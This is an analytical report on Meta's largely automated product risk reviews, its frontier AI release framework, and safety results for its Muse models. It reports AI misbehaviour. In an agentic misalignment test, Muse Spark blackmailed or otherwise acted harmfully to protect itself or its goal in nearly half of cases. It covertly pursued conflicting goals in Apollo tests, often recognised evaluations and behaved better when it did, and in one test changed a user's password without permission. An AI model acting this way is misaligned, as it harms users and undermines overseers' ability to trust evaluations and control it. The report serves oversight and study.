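| Start | Experts gather information and fill in forms | The product team answers a questionnaire |
| Decision | Reviewers from several departments discuss the risks | The team gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements |
| Conditions | Privacy engineers check the design and code | The team verifies that it has met the requirements |
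| Launch | Risk assessors must approve it | It can usually go ahead without a human review |
| Human review | Standard | For some projects, such as those with new risks or whose teams want advice |

The product team now supplies the facts, confirms that it has met the conditions and, in most cases, decides whether to ask for a human reviewer. The result therefore depends heavily on what the team notices. For example, a WhatsApp team might build a feature that shows a group which of its members are awake, based on when they last opened the app. One question on the questionnaire is whether the feature collects new data, and the team truthfully answers no, because WhatsApp already has those times. The system returns its standard requirements and the feature launches. A human reviewer might have asked what a stalker could learn from it. A better questionnaire could include that question, but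 only if its writers had thought of the problem.

Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger had seen some earlier self-assessments become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta's *Privacy progress update*, however, says privacy is a core part of how the company evaluates its engineering teams. An engineer could well be judged on both privacy and speed, and the weight given to each would then matter most when a review threatened a deadline.

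Krieger accepted that some automation would improve the process. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more positive. She thought automated flagging could cut duplicate work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it.

### Children, AI safety and integrity

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions. But the internal documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and integrity.

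Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new process would apply first to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. Accessibility, intellectual property and copyright would probably follow. The first group probably includes at least part of AI safety. Sherman didn't name integrity, but Meta often uses "safety and security" for that work.

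Meta may not automate every decision in an area that is in scope for automation. A rule that hides teenagers' birthdays from strangers is easy to write and check, but it's much harder to write a rule for when a chatbot has become too affectionate with a 14-year-old. Meta hasn't published a list of the youth safety questions that its system can decide without human review.

British campaigners overstated what NPR had reported. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter from several groups to the communications regulator Ofcom, said that Meta intended to use AI for 90% of its assessments, including those on child safety and misinformation. NPR had reported "up to" 90%, and had said that Meta was considering automating assessments in those two areas.

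### The European Union and Britain

Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, according to an internal announcement seen by NPR. NPR concluded that EU users might be somewhat insulated from the change. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content, so Meta had a legal reason to be more careful there. But the announcement concerned who would decide, and the Irish office could presumably use the same questionnaire and software.

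The campaigners asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mostly by automation would not normally meet the standard in Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom replied that companies should tell it who had completed, reviewed and approved an assessment, according to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025). Later that month, Ofcom officials accepted the use of AI if humans remained accountable, according to Figueiredo's *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* (2025). This condition is weaker than the one the campaigners wanted, because a manager can be accountable for many assessments without reading them all.

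### Meta's reply

Meta told NPR that it wanted to streamline decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues," and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. It also pointed to the billions of dollars it had spent on privacy.

Meta responded to the campaigners by accusing them of deliberately misstating its approach, and told The Guardian, "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk." A spokesperson said the system was a tool built by Meta's experts to help teams find out which legal and policy requirements apply to a product.

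Sherman called parts of NPR's report "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that people still controlled the process. According to the IAPP, Meta said the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. But Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said Meta had looked at the decisions its reviewers kept making and worked out which ones it could write down in advance.

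He gave data deletion as an example. People write the deletion rules, and software then applies them to a new product before a final human review. If the software flags a problem, or if the rules don't cover something, the matter also goes to a person. Sherman said the automation was for questions that didn't need nuanced discussion.

This defense is reasonable if the software only applies rules that experts have already agreed on. A reviewer checking the same deletion rule for the 300th time adds little and may be less consistent than a program. The documents describe the instant decision as AI-driven, but much of the work may just be applying rules like this one.

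Sherman's example is harder to reconcile with Meta's statement to NPR. He described a final human review, but Meta said it was auditing projects that humans hadn't assessed, so at least some launches must have gone ahead without one. Humans may control the process in that they write the rules and check samples of the results, but NPR's sources worried that nobody would look at a particular feature and imagine how it could go wrong. Meta's reply doesn't really address that worry for cases the software classifies as routine.

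### The October 2025 cuts

On October 23, 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization. Protti wrote in a memo to the staff that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did" (Molla, *Meta says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*). He attributed this to the move from manual reviews to a more automated process.

Most of the more than 100 people who lost their jobs reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's account of a New York Times report. This is further evidence that the automation reached integrity reviews. CPO Magazine reports that some of the staff worked on AI safety, but it dates Protti's memo to October 29, six days after the first press report, so its details may be unreliable.

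The cuts make Meta's earlier reply less convincing. The IAPP had reported Meta as saying that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews, but by October Protti was explaining the job cuts by the move away from manual reviews. Software still may not have replaced human reviews of difficult launches, since Meta continued to promise that people would review products with high or new risks.

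It is hard to tell what share of its reviewers Meta cut, because it describes its product risk and compliance organization as "dozens of teams" but doesn't give a headcount. Cutting 100 jobs would remove half of a staff of 200 but only 5% of a staff of 2,000. Shibu reports that Meta had 75,945 employees that June, so 100 jobs were about 0.13% of the whole company.

The Week also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. Blocking a dangerous feature slows development, but so does taking six weeks to approve a harmless one, so the complaint doesn't show whether the team was doing its job or was inefficient.

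### The process in 2026

In March 2026, Protti announced that Meta was turning its Privacy Review into a broader Risk Review "with AI at its core." The AI can now fill in documents, find the requirements that apply to a product, and scan proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. This could catch mistakes much earlier than a review just before launch would.

Protti described manual processes as "the fallback — not the default." He wrote that in most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. He didn't make clear whether an expert checks every case before launch or only a sample. This was also the main uncertainty in Sherman's earlier account.

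Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov reported in June that Meta had about 500 requirements and that roughly half of them now relied on automated verifiers. The other half must depend on something else, such as a reviewer or the product team's own confirmation. When a new AI product raises a question that no requirement covers, senior specialists are supposed to decide it, and Meta then turns their decision into a requirement for later products. This saves work, but a mistake in their decision could spread to every product that falls under the new requirement.

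Meta now says it reviews 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. That is 29% more than in January 2025, though the newer figure may include reviews for risks other than privacy.

The company-wide layoffs of May 2026 were part of a larger plan for automation. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by bdnews24, reports that executives had planned for AI agents to take over much of the company's daily work, but that internal data suggested the agents weren't delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for. It isn't known how many of the people who left in May worked on risk reviews. The agents' disappointing results are only weak evidence about the review system, because checking code against a fixed rule is easier than doing an employee's job.

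### A hypothetical estimate of missed risks

How well the automated system works would depend on how many risky launches it misses. In an example with invented percentages, Meta automates 9,000 of 10,000 reviews, and 1% of those 9,000, or 90 launches, carry a serious risk that a careful person would have caught. If the system misses one in ten of these risky launches, 9 reach users without anyone noticing the danger.

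The result rises in proportion to the miss rate. It rises just as quickly with the share of risky launches among those that Meta treats as routine:

| Share of risky launches that the system misses | Missed launches if 1% are risky | Missed launches if 3% are risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 | About 3 |
| 5% | 4 or 5 | 13 or 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 20% | 18 | 54 |
| 50% | 45 | 135 |

At Meta's current rate of 1,800 reviews a month, or 21,600 a year, the original assumptions would give about 19 missed launches a year. Every input to that estimate except the number of reviews is an assumption.

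Human reviewers miss risks too, so we also need to estimate how many the old process missed. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reviews that Meta doesn't automate are risky. If people did all 10,000 reviews under the old process and missed a tenth of the risks, they would have missed 9 in routine launches and 20 in difficult ones, for a total of 29. The software might miss twice as many in routine launches, or 18. But if reviewers used the time they saved to halve their misses in difficult launches to 10, the total would be 28, one fewer than before.

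This is the best argument for automation, and Protti makes a version of it when he writes that experts can focus on the most important cases. The argument holds only if Meta keeps enough of those experts. If the company lets some go and those who remain are as busy as before, they will still miss 20 difficult cases, and the total rises to 38. So the October cuts matter even if the software is good.

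Audits can find some of the mistakes, but a small audit can easily miss them all. If Meta checked a random 5% of the 9,000 automated decisions (450 launches), there would be about a 63% chance (0.95^9) that the sample would include none of the 9 missed risks. Meta could improve the odds by checking more of the launches that affect children. Meta's engineers have described another automated system in which the company already samples decisions every night and compares them with answers that have passed review. Even a good audit comes after the launch, when users may already have been harmed.

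To allow a real estimate, Meta would have to publish how many launches no person examines beforehand, and what share of them experts find risky when they review a random sample from scratch. It would also have to publish the miss rates of the software and of the earlier human process, measured in the same way. The severity of the harms matters too, since nine confusing privacy notices are less serious than one feature that helps adults find children. To show whether reviewers still have authority, Meta could report how often they reject or delay a launch and how often product teams ask for their opinion.

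Of these figures, Meta publishes only a monthly total of reviews. The FTC can also request the quarterly report, which lists every privacy decision. The order doesn't give the FTC a similar list of decisions about misinformation or about risks to children that don't involve their data.

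## Who signs off on a frontier model under Meta's written rules

Most ordinary launches at Meta can now go ahead without a person first reviewing their risks, but a frontier model still needs a senior officer's approval. Meta set out its first rules for that approval in the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, in line with safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. In April 2026 it replaced them with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the latest known version.

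### The five steps of a release

Meta divides the process into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. During the second stage, Meta rates the model's risk before safeguards, and it begins the third by assessing the risk that remains after them.

| Step | Who acts | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Staff, with outside experts where relevant | Nothing specific, but findings can go to senior decision-makers |
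| Evaluate and mitigate | Staff and leaders from several departments, with outside experts where appropriate | Nothing specific, though a high score on the first cyber tests holds up the release |
| Assign a risk threshold | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | A low rating, which would allow a release without special safeguards |
| Assess residual risk | Staff; the research or product teams then review the result | Nothing specific |
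| Decide | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Approval, until they get more tests or safeguards |

In the first step, staff describe the model they plan to build and how Meta intends to release it. They compare it with existing models to predict which risks they will have to test for. They also hold workshops to work out threat scenarios, chains of events that could end in a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with little training learns enough from a model to make a known chemical weapon.

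Meta's staff choose the tests for the second step according to what the model can do, not from a fixed list. They will usually run cyberattack tests on a model that codes well, for example. Meta keeps some tests from the teams that train the model, because those teams could end up training it to pass them. This gives the testers some independence from the developers, even though both may work for the same executive.

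The two officers then assign one of three thresholds. A model is "moderate or lower" if it couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario. It is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard could reduce the risk enough under the planned type of release.

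That last condition makes the rating depend on the release plan. Suppose a model could give a terrorist group an essential step in making a virus. It might be rated critical if Meta planned to publish the weights, because anyone could then train the safeguards away, but only high if Meta planned to keep the weights and filter the answers. An officer can therefore lower the rating by changing the plan, which is reasonable because the danger changes too.

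Staff usually assess residual risk by going through the threat scenarios again with the safeguards in place. For a closed model, they assume attackers who try to trick it through its normal interface, and for an open model, they also assume attackers who can retrain it.

Meta gives an example of acceptable results on BioTIER, a set of requests that includes information useful for biological weapons. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary tests and at least 40% of the time under attack. An attacker who tried three methods that each worked 60% of the time would succeed with at least one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4^3), if the results were independent.

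The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the "reliable refusal" that Meta requires in the same passage, even though a single unsafe answer isn't enough to produce a weapon. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models.

In the last step, an officer can ask for more information, require more safeguards or approve the model, but can't reject it outright. An officer who thinks a model should never be released can only keep sending it back, and the developers can keep returning with a better version.

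Some releases, such as trials with a small percentage of users, may not go through all of this. Such a trial could still reach many people, since one percent of a billion users would be ten million. Meta requires a preliminary assessment before a trial if the model is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than models in earlier trials or releases, but it isn't clear whether one of the two officers must approve the trial.

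Meta presumes that an approved model keeps its rating after minor changes, even if they make it somewhat more capable in a dangerous area. Major changes, such as giving the model tools that let it act as an agent, can require a new public report. Meta doesn't name the person who decides which changes are major.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Meta called the 2026 framework "more rigorous" than the first. That is true of some clauses, but others became looser.

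| Rule | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed "leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Tighter on responsibility, but one person may be enough |
| Test for critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario | Also covers development that could substantially contribute to one | Tighter |
| Test for high | "Significant uplift" toward a scenario | Release could substantially contribute to one | Slightly tighter at most |
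| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered | Tighter |
| Response to critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser wording, similar conditions |
| Response to high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser default, clearer conditions |
| Access to risky models | A small number of experts (critical) or a core research team (high) | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
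| Review of the rules | No deadline | At least once a year | Tighter |

In the 2025 version, Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that a threat scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. This was a very demanding test. A model that cut the time needed to make a nerve agent from two years to three months might not have met it, because a patient group could still have made the agent without the model. Meta could also have argued that its model wasn't unique because a rival's could do the same. The 2026 test only requires the model to be a "material factor."

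According to Meta's change log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. But the 2025 test for high was already significant uplift, which would have covered the nerve agent example, so the real change is at the critical level. Even there, a planned release has to uniquely enable a scenario for the model to be rated critical, and a model that would only contribute substantially once released is rated high.

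Meta's choice of comparison also matters. In 2026 Meta tightened its "net new" criterion by specifying that general-purpose AI doesn't count as an existing tool, so a harm can count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, the people without the new model can still use existing AI models. A model that only matched a rival's might therefore show no uplift, even if it helped much more than a textbook would.

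Meta loosened one part of its cyber test and tightened another. The 2025 scenario was an automated attack on a fully patched company network with state-of-the-art security. The target now needs only typical security for its kind, but the attack must cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In Meta's example of a high rating, the model completes a realistic attack without setting off any standard alarm, so an attack that set off an alarm after stealing a hospital's records wouldn't match it.

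The new rules on loss of control address the risk that Meta could lose its ability to judge whether a model is safe before release or to monitor it afterward. Staff start with simple tests, such as whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model passes any of these tests, staff give it harder ones.

For some of the harder tests, such as whether a model can evade its monitors undetected, Meta treats the model as having the ability unless staff can rule it out with reasonable confidence. Meta also looks at what a model tends to do. Its example criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by agents.

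Meta could be late to spot another of its signs of danger, a substantial speed-up in AI progress. Staff can check whether a model reaches top scores within six months of a benchmark's publication, but they would need to see this in several fields, on at least two recent benchmarks in each. By then, progress might have been unusually fast for a year or more. Meta can also act on a quicker sign, a model that does the work of a senior research engineer.

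Meta's written rules still set no threshold for some well-known dangers, which Meta lists as subjects for more research. These include a model copying its own weights out of Meta's systems, a model gaining money and computing power without permission, and people gradually losing the ability to supervise systems they depend on. The list also includes nuclear and radiological risks and AI control of machines such as drones.

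Neither version of the framework requires a permanent stop, although "Stop development" sounds much stricter than "Develop with Mitigations." Under the 2025 version, Meta would pause work on a critical model and check for other barriers to a catastrophe. If it found one, it could add it to the framework as a new scenario and rate the model again. Otherwise, work would stop until staff found adequate safeguards.

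Under the 2026 text, Meta must still stop development until it has completed its assessments and shown that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The text drops the option of rating a model again after adding a barrier to the framework. However, it doesn't name the person who decides that development may continue.

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is more important. In 2025 Meta said it wouldn't release a high-risk model externally and would reduce the risk to moderate. It presumably meant to allow a release after that, but didn't say so. Meta can now release a high-risk model once it has "defined, implemented and validated" enough safeguards.

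The new test therefore covers more models, but the response depends more on judgement. In 2025 staff could argue that a model was high risk and that the rule was not to release it. Now they also have to show that the safeguards aren't good enough, and the officers decide whether the staff are right.

### Who has the last word

The framework describes approval in two different ways. Under its description of the final step, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model. Under the accountability section, the director runs the process, but the Chief AI Officer must approve a deployment.

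The passages are easier to reconcile if either officer can send a model back but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. Under the first passage alone, the director could release a model against the Chief AI Officer's wishes, which is hard to believe because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director. Meta hasn't explained which reading it uses.

Neither reading gives the director a veto. If the director wants six more weeks of tests on a model's knowledge of viruses and the Chief AI Officer thinks the existing tests are enough, the Chief AI Officer can approve the model under either passage. The framework doesn't require him to wait for tests the director has requested.

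The director has a stronger formal position when the two assign the threshold, because that passage names both officers. A director who rejected a moderate rating might delay the release, since the threshold determines which safeguards a model needs before Meta can consider deploying it. But Meta has no published rule for settling a disagreement between the two, and the director would be opposing their own boss.

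The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the people who build the models. Under the framework, he oversees all testing and safeguards and provides the director's staff, money and computing power, so a director who blocked a release might have to ask him for a bigger budget soon afterward.

Both officers also confirm changes to the framework. If a model scored 38% on a test with a minimum of 40%, engineers could improve the model, or the officers could approve a lower minimum. Meta promises to publish each change with a reason, so outsiders would probably notice it. But the framework doesn't require anyone outside this chain of command to agree to a change first.

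### One accountable executive or an independent veto

Meta's 2025 chatbot standards show why it can help to make one executive responsible. Several departments had approved the standards, so outsiders couldn't tell who should have caught the passage on children. The "leadership team" in the 2025 framework could have caused the same problem. If a frontier model causes a disaster under the 2026 rules, Wang can't easily claim he thought someone else was checking.

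If a filter is weak, an outside reviewer can withhold approval, but Wang can also assign 20 engineers to fix it that afternoon. He also has to consider what people lose if Meta holds back a useful model. Meta's framework calls for considering benefits as well as risks, and a reviewer whose only job is to prevent disasters has little reason to approve a model.

But an executive who expects to take the blame for a disaster may still take the risk. The rewards of a launch are quick and fairly certain, while a catastrophe is unlikely and may come years later. Blame is also least useful for the harms this framework covers. By Meta's criteria, they are catastrophic and either immediate or impossible to put right, so firing the executive afterward would do little for the victims.

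Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal analysis, notes that banks and public companies routinely use independent testing because managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. At Meta, an independent board committee already protects the chief privacy officer for product from dismissal, but the framework gives the Director of Alignment and Risk no such protection.

Requiring two signatures would be a middle course. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If both must approve and they judge independently, only 1% of dangerous models get through (0.1 × 0.1), but Meta also holds back 19% of safe models (1 − 0.9^2).

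If the director always follows the boss, the second signature changes nothing, and 10% of dangerous models still get through. A veto is therefore much more useful if its holder reports to a different boss. Such a veto also delays more products, which is a good reason to limit it to catastrophic risk.

OpenAI doesn't give its internal safety group a veto either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and company leaders can accept or reject its advice. The main difference from Meta is that a board committee on safety and security oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. Meta's framework mentions no committee with that power.

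Zuckerberg has no formal role in approving a frontier model under Meta's framework, but he is Wang's boss. In August 2026 he met Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products, to discuss Muse, an AI agent that Meta had delayed over safety concerns. A 14-person startup called Instinct had released a similar product. Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks, according to three people with knowledge of the meeting cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

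Two of those people said that Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on September 8. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct was the reason and pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to get it right.

This was a product launch, and no public evidence shows that the two officers had to make a new decision about it under the framework. Changing a password is also far from a catastrophe. But if the account is right, Zuckerberg himself settled a dispute between safety and speed, with the executive who signs off on frontier models in the room. A safety director with a veto over Wang might still have had to argue the case with Zuckerberg.

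### Other checks inside Meta

A frontier model that goes into a Meta product seems to need a second approval, from the company's largely automated product risk review. That review covers many ordinary harms that the framework leaves out.

Meta also uses a "Lines of Defense" model. In the usual version, the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate group checks their work, and auditors check both. At Meta, an internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk and whether product teams follow the rules. Meta says this function has enough access and resources.

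A periodic review can find that staff repeatedly skipped a test in past releases, but it is less useful for catching a skipped test just before the next one. Meta gives the governance function no stated power to delay a release and doesn't say whom it reports to.

The board of directors oversees "product and regulatory compliance." Under the framework, it doesn't vote on releases or receive reports on a fixed schedule. The directors could surely ask about a model that worried them, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell them when Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk disagree.

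In April 2026 Meta was developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework or substantial dangers to the public. They would be able to report anonymously and get updates afterward. Meta promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation in good faith or refuses to do something illegal.

All these reports will go to Wang, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the governance function. That makes sense for most complaints, because Wang can fix a problem quickly. But if an engineer reports that Wang approved a model without the required tests, Wang will get that report too. In a small team, a detailed description of a meeting may be enough to identify who wrote an anonymous report. Because the governance function also gets a copy, Wang couldn't ignore the complaint without others knowing.

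The procedure Meta describes uses internal channels. It would help an employee more if someone outside Wang's division had to investigate complaints about him.

### California's law and the White House accord

Meta can change its own framework, but not laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI (2026) listed among the legal requirements when it published a new document on how its safety practices fit the law. As its name suggests, the act deals with openness, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the state must approve a model before release. Such a law can still make sign-off more careful, because executives who know that outsiders will see their reasons for a release must be able to defend them.

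OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond current law, so readers can get some idea of which promises OpenAI could drop without breaking the law. Meta's framework mixes legal requirements with voluntary commitments. For example, Meta promises to give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models that employees use internally, but only "as appropriate." The framework doesn't make clear how much of this the law requires.

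The newest commitments date from September 29, 2026, when Donald Trump and executives from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Mondaq, it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance.

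The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The first two layers resemble what Meta already promised. The outside auditor would be new, because under its framework Meta brings in external experts only where it thinks appropriate, mostly to help with tests, and doesn't have them check whether it followed its own process.

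The board committee could matter even more to the Director of Alignment and Risk. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is supposed to receive reports from the teams that operate the controls as well as from the auditors. If Meta lets those reports reach the committee without Wang editing them, the director could raise an objection above him.

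The auditor's job is to find out whether controls are "operating as intended." Meta's rules give the Chief AI Officer the final say, so if Wang overruled the director and approved a model, an auditor could correctly report that the process had worked as designed. The accord doesn't give the auditor or the committee a vote on releases, though a determined committee could perhaps use its duty to get problems fixed as a reason to demand a delay.

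The accord also sets no common testing method and doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Meta can presumably choose and pay its own auditor. It is not known to have named an auditor or a committee. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which might make the audits easier to compare.

The accord doesn't go much further than what frontier developers had already promised, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The newsletter's examples are Anthropic and OpenAI, which had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The accord adds more to Meta's commitments, because Meta's framework contains nothing comparable. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's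 *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

The federal government may also look at models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for this, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Meta was among the companies that went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft of the procedure. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House didn't plan to publish it. If Meta takes part, outsiders won't know what officials test for or whether Wang has to wait for their answer.

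## How the release rules worked for the Muse models

Muse Spark is the first model known to have gone through the release process in Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta released it on April 8, 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, and used it to run the Meta AI assistant. By July, two later versions had also gone through the process, and Meta had published a report on each of the three models showing how it rated them. Press accounts and executives' statements from August to November give some idea of what happened when safety and a launch date seemed to conflict.

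### Muse Spark's rating and safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and as moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta gave the high rating because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack.

Some of the evidence came from questions about practical laboratory work, on which Muse Spark did much better than human experts. Meta also tested the model on steps that tend to hold back real attackers. It scored 66.7% on the chemical tasks and 50.0% on the biological ones, while an open model that Meta didn't name scored 53.3% and 56.3%. Meta kept the high rating even though people could already get similar help from an open model. Its framework doesn't count general-purpose AI as an existing tool when judging how much danger a new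 model adds.

Meta then added three kinds of safeguard. The model refuses dangerous requests, one system detects and deters people who keep making them, and another looks for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over a long period. With these in place, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

On BioTIER, the set of dangerous biology requests, Muse Spark refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time. Meta's example of an acceptable score is 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, but the comparison may favor Muse Spark because Meta tested its own model inside the finished product, with all the filters, and tested its rivals' models through developer interfaces that may omit some of their filters.

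Muse Spark did worse against persistent attackers. In one part of StrongREJECT, another AI model keeps adapting a forbidden request over several messages. These attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 31.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. The test covers forbidden content in general, and Meta ran it without the product's filters, so it doesn't measure how easily someone could get weapons advice from Meta AI. Outside red teamers also found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

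Outsiders can check the refusal scores by running similar tests on Meta AI, but they can't check the two monitoring systems because Meta withholds the details to avoid helping attackers. That is a sensible reason, but it means the approval rested partly on evidence the public can't see.

The loss-of-control rating was a closer decision than "moderate or lower" suggests. In a test called Agentic Misalignment, a model manages a fictional company's email and learns, for instance, that the company plans to replace it. The model can protect itself or its goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an employee. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

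In its framework, Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate on a test of misaligned behavior by agents. With the margin of error, Muse Spark's result ranges from about 43% to 52.5%, so its true rate could be above that limit. Meta published the framework in the same month as the model and may already have known the score. A limit set before the tests would be more convincing, though the timing doesn't show that anyone chose this one to fit the result.

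Meta said this risk didn't apply yet, because Meta AI couldn't send emails or take similar actions for its users. It also said the scenarios are unrealistic, since they leave the model no ethical way to protect its goal. Both points are fair, but the first held only until September, when Meta released an agent.

### Evaluation awareness in Muse Spark

Meta also worked with Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them. In some tests, a model finds information suggesting that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developer wants, and Apollo checks whether the model secretly acts to advance that goal. Muse Spark did this to a limited extent in realistic settings, and much more often when it had a strong goal and favorable conditions.

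Apollo also noticed that Muse Spark often recognized the tests. In its reasoning, the model called scenarios "alignment tests," named organizations such as Apollo, and decided to behave well because someone was evaluating its safety. Apollo had never seen a higher rate of evaluation awareness in any model. Meta gives this ranking but no percentage in its discussion of the finding.

A hypothetical example shows why this weakens the case for approval. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If both kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. Now suppose the dangerous model can tell it is being tested four times out of five, and always behaves well when it can. It then passes 84% of the time, so a pass raises the chance of safety only to 53%, although the person approving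 the release sees the same result.

To investigate, Meta had an AI classifier read Muse Spark's reasoning in Meta's own set of alignment tests. On average, the reasoning contained at least a suspicion of an alignment test in 10.9% of samples, and clear recognition of one in 3.9%. The rate of suspicion was 17.6% on public tests but 1.0% on private ones (Meta's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%). The training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's private tests may have been more realistic.

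Meta then compared samples in which the model expressed awareness with those in which it didn't. It found statistically significant differences on three tests, and on all three the model did better when it expressed awareness:

| Test | What it measures | No awareness expressed | Awareness expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | How often the model rightly declines to answer | 57% | 82% |
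| CharXiv Missing Images | How often it invents details of an image it never received | 32% | 14% |
| IHEval | How well it follows the right instruction when instructions conflict | 82% | 87% |

These differences had little effect on the overall scores, because the model expressed awareness in less than a tenth of the samples on each test. On AbstentionBench, for example, a 25-point advantage in 8.5% of samples adds about two points to the overall score.

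Meta's main result is that awareness affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. But the model never expressed awareness in some of those 20, and Meta describes its comparison as covering ten. Some of the ten had too little data to show an effect. On the test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Muse Spark expressed awareness in 3 of 1,319 samples.

A bigger problem is that Meta's method counts a sample as unaware if the model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Suppose Muse Spark knew it was being tested on every question in DeceptionBench, which measures lying, but said so only a third of the time. It would behave equally well whether or not it mentioned the test, and the comparison would find no effect. Meta acknowledges that a model may act on awareness without expressing it, and calls the analysis preliminary.

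Meta concluded that the finding didn't change its risk ratings, since the model expressed almost no awareness of being evaluated in the tests of dangerous abilities. This reasoning is fairly strong for chemical and biological weapons, where Muse Spark had already scored high enough for Meta to require safeguards. It is weaker for loss of control, because that rating depended partly on how the model tends to behave. Meta also admits that it can't rule out a model sophisticated enough to make a whole set of results look credible.

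### Muse Spark 1.1 as a worked example

Between the two main versions, Meta released Muse Spark Contemplating, in which several AI agents work on a hard problem together. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives it the same ratings as Muse Spark. Meta didn't repeat the practical hacking tests, because people could use this version only through a chat window that lacked the tools such attacks need.

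On July 9, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in Meta AI and opened it to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools and build agents with it. Meta based its assessment on the developer version, which gave users the most freedom.

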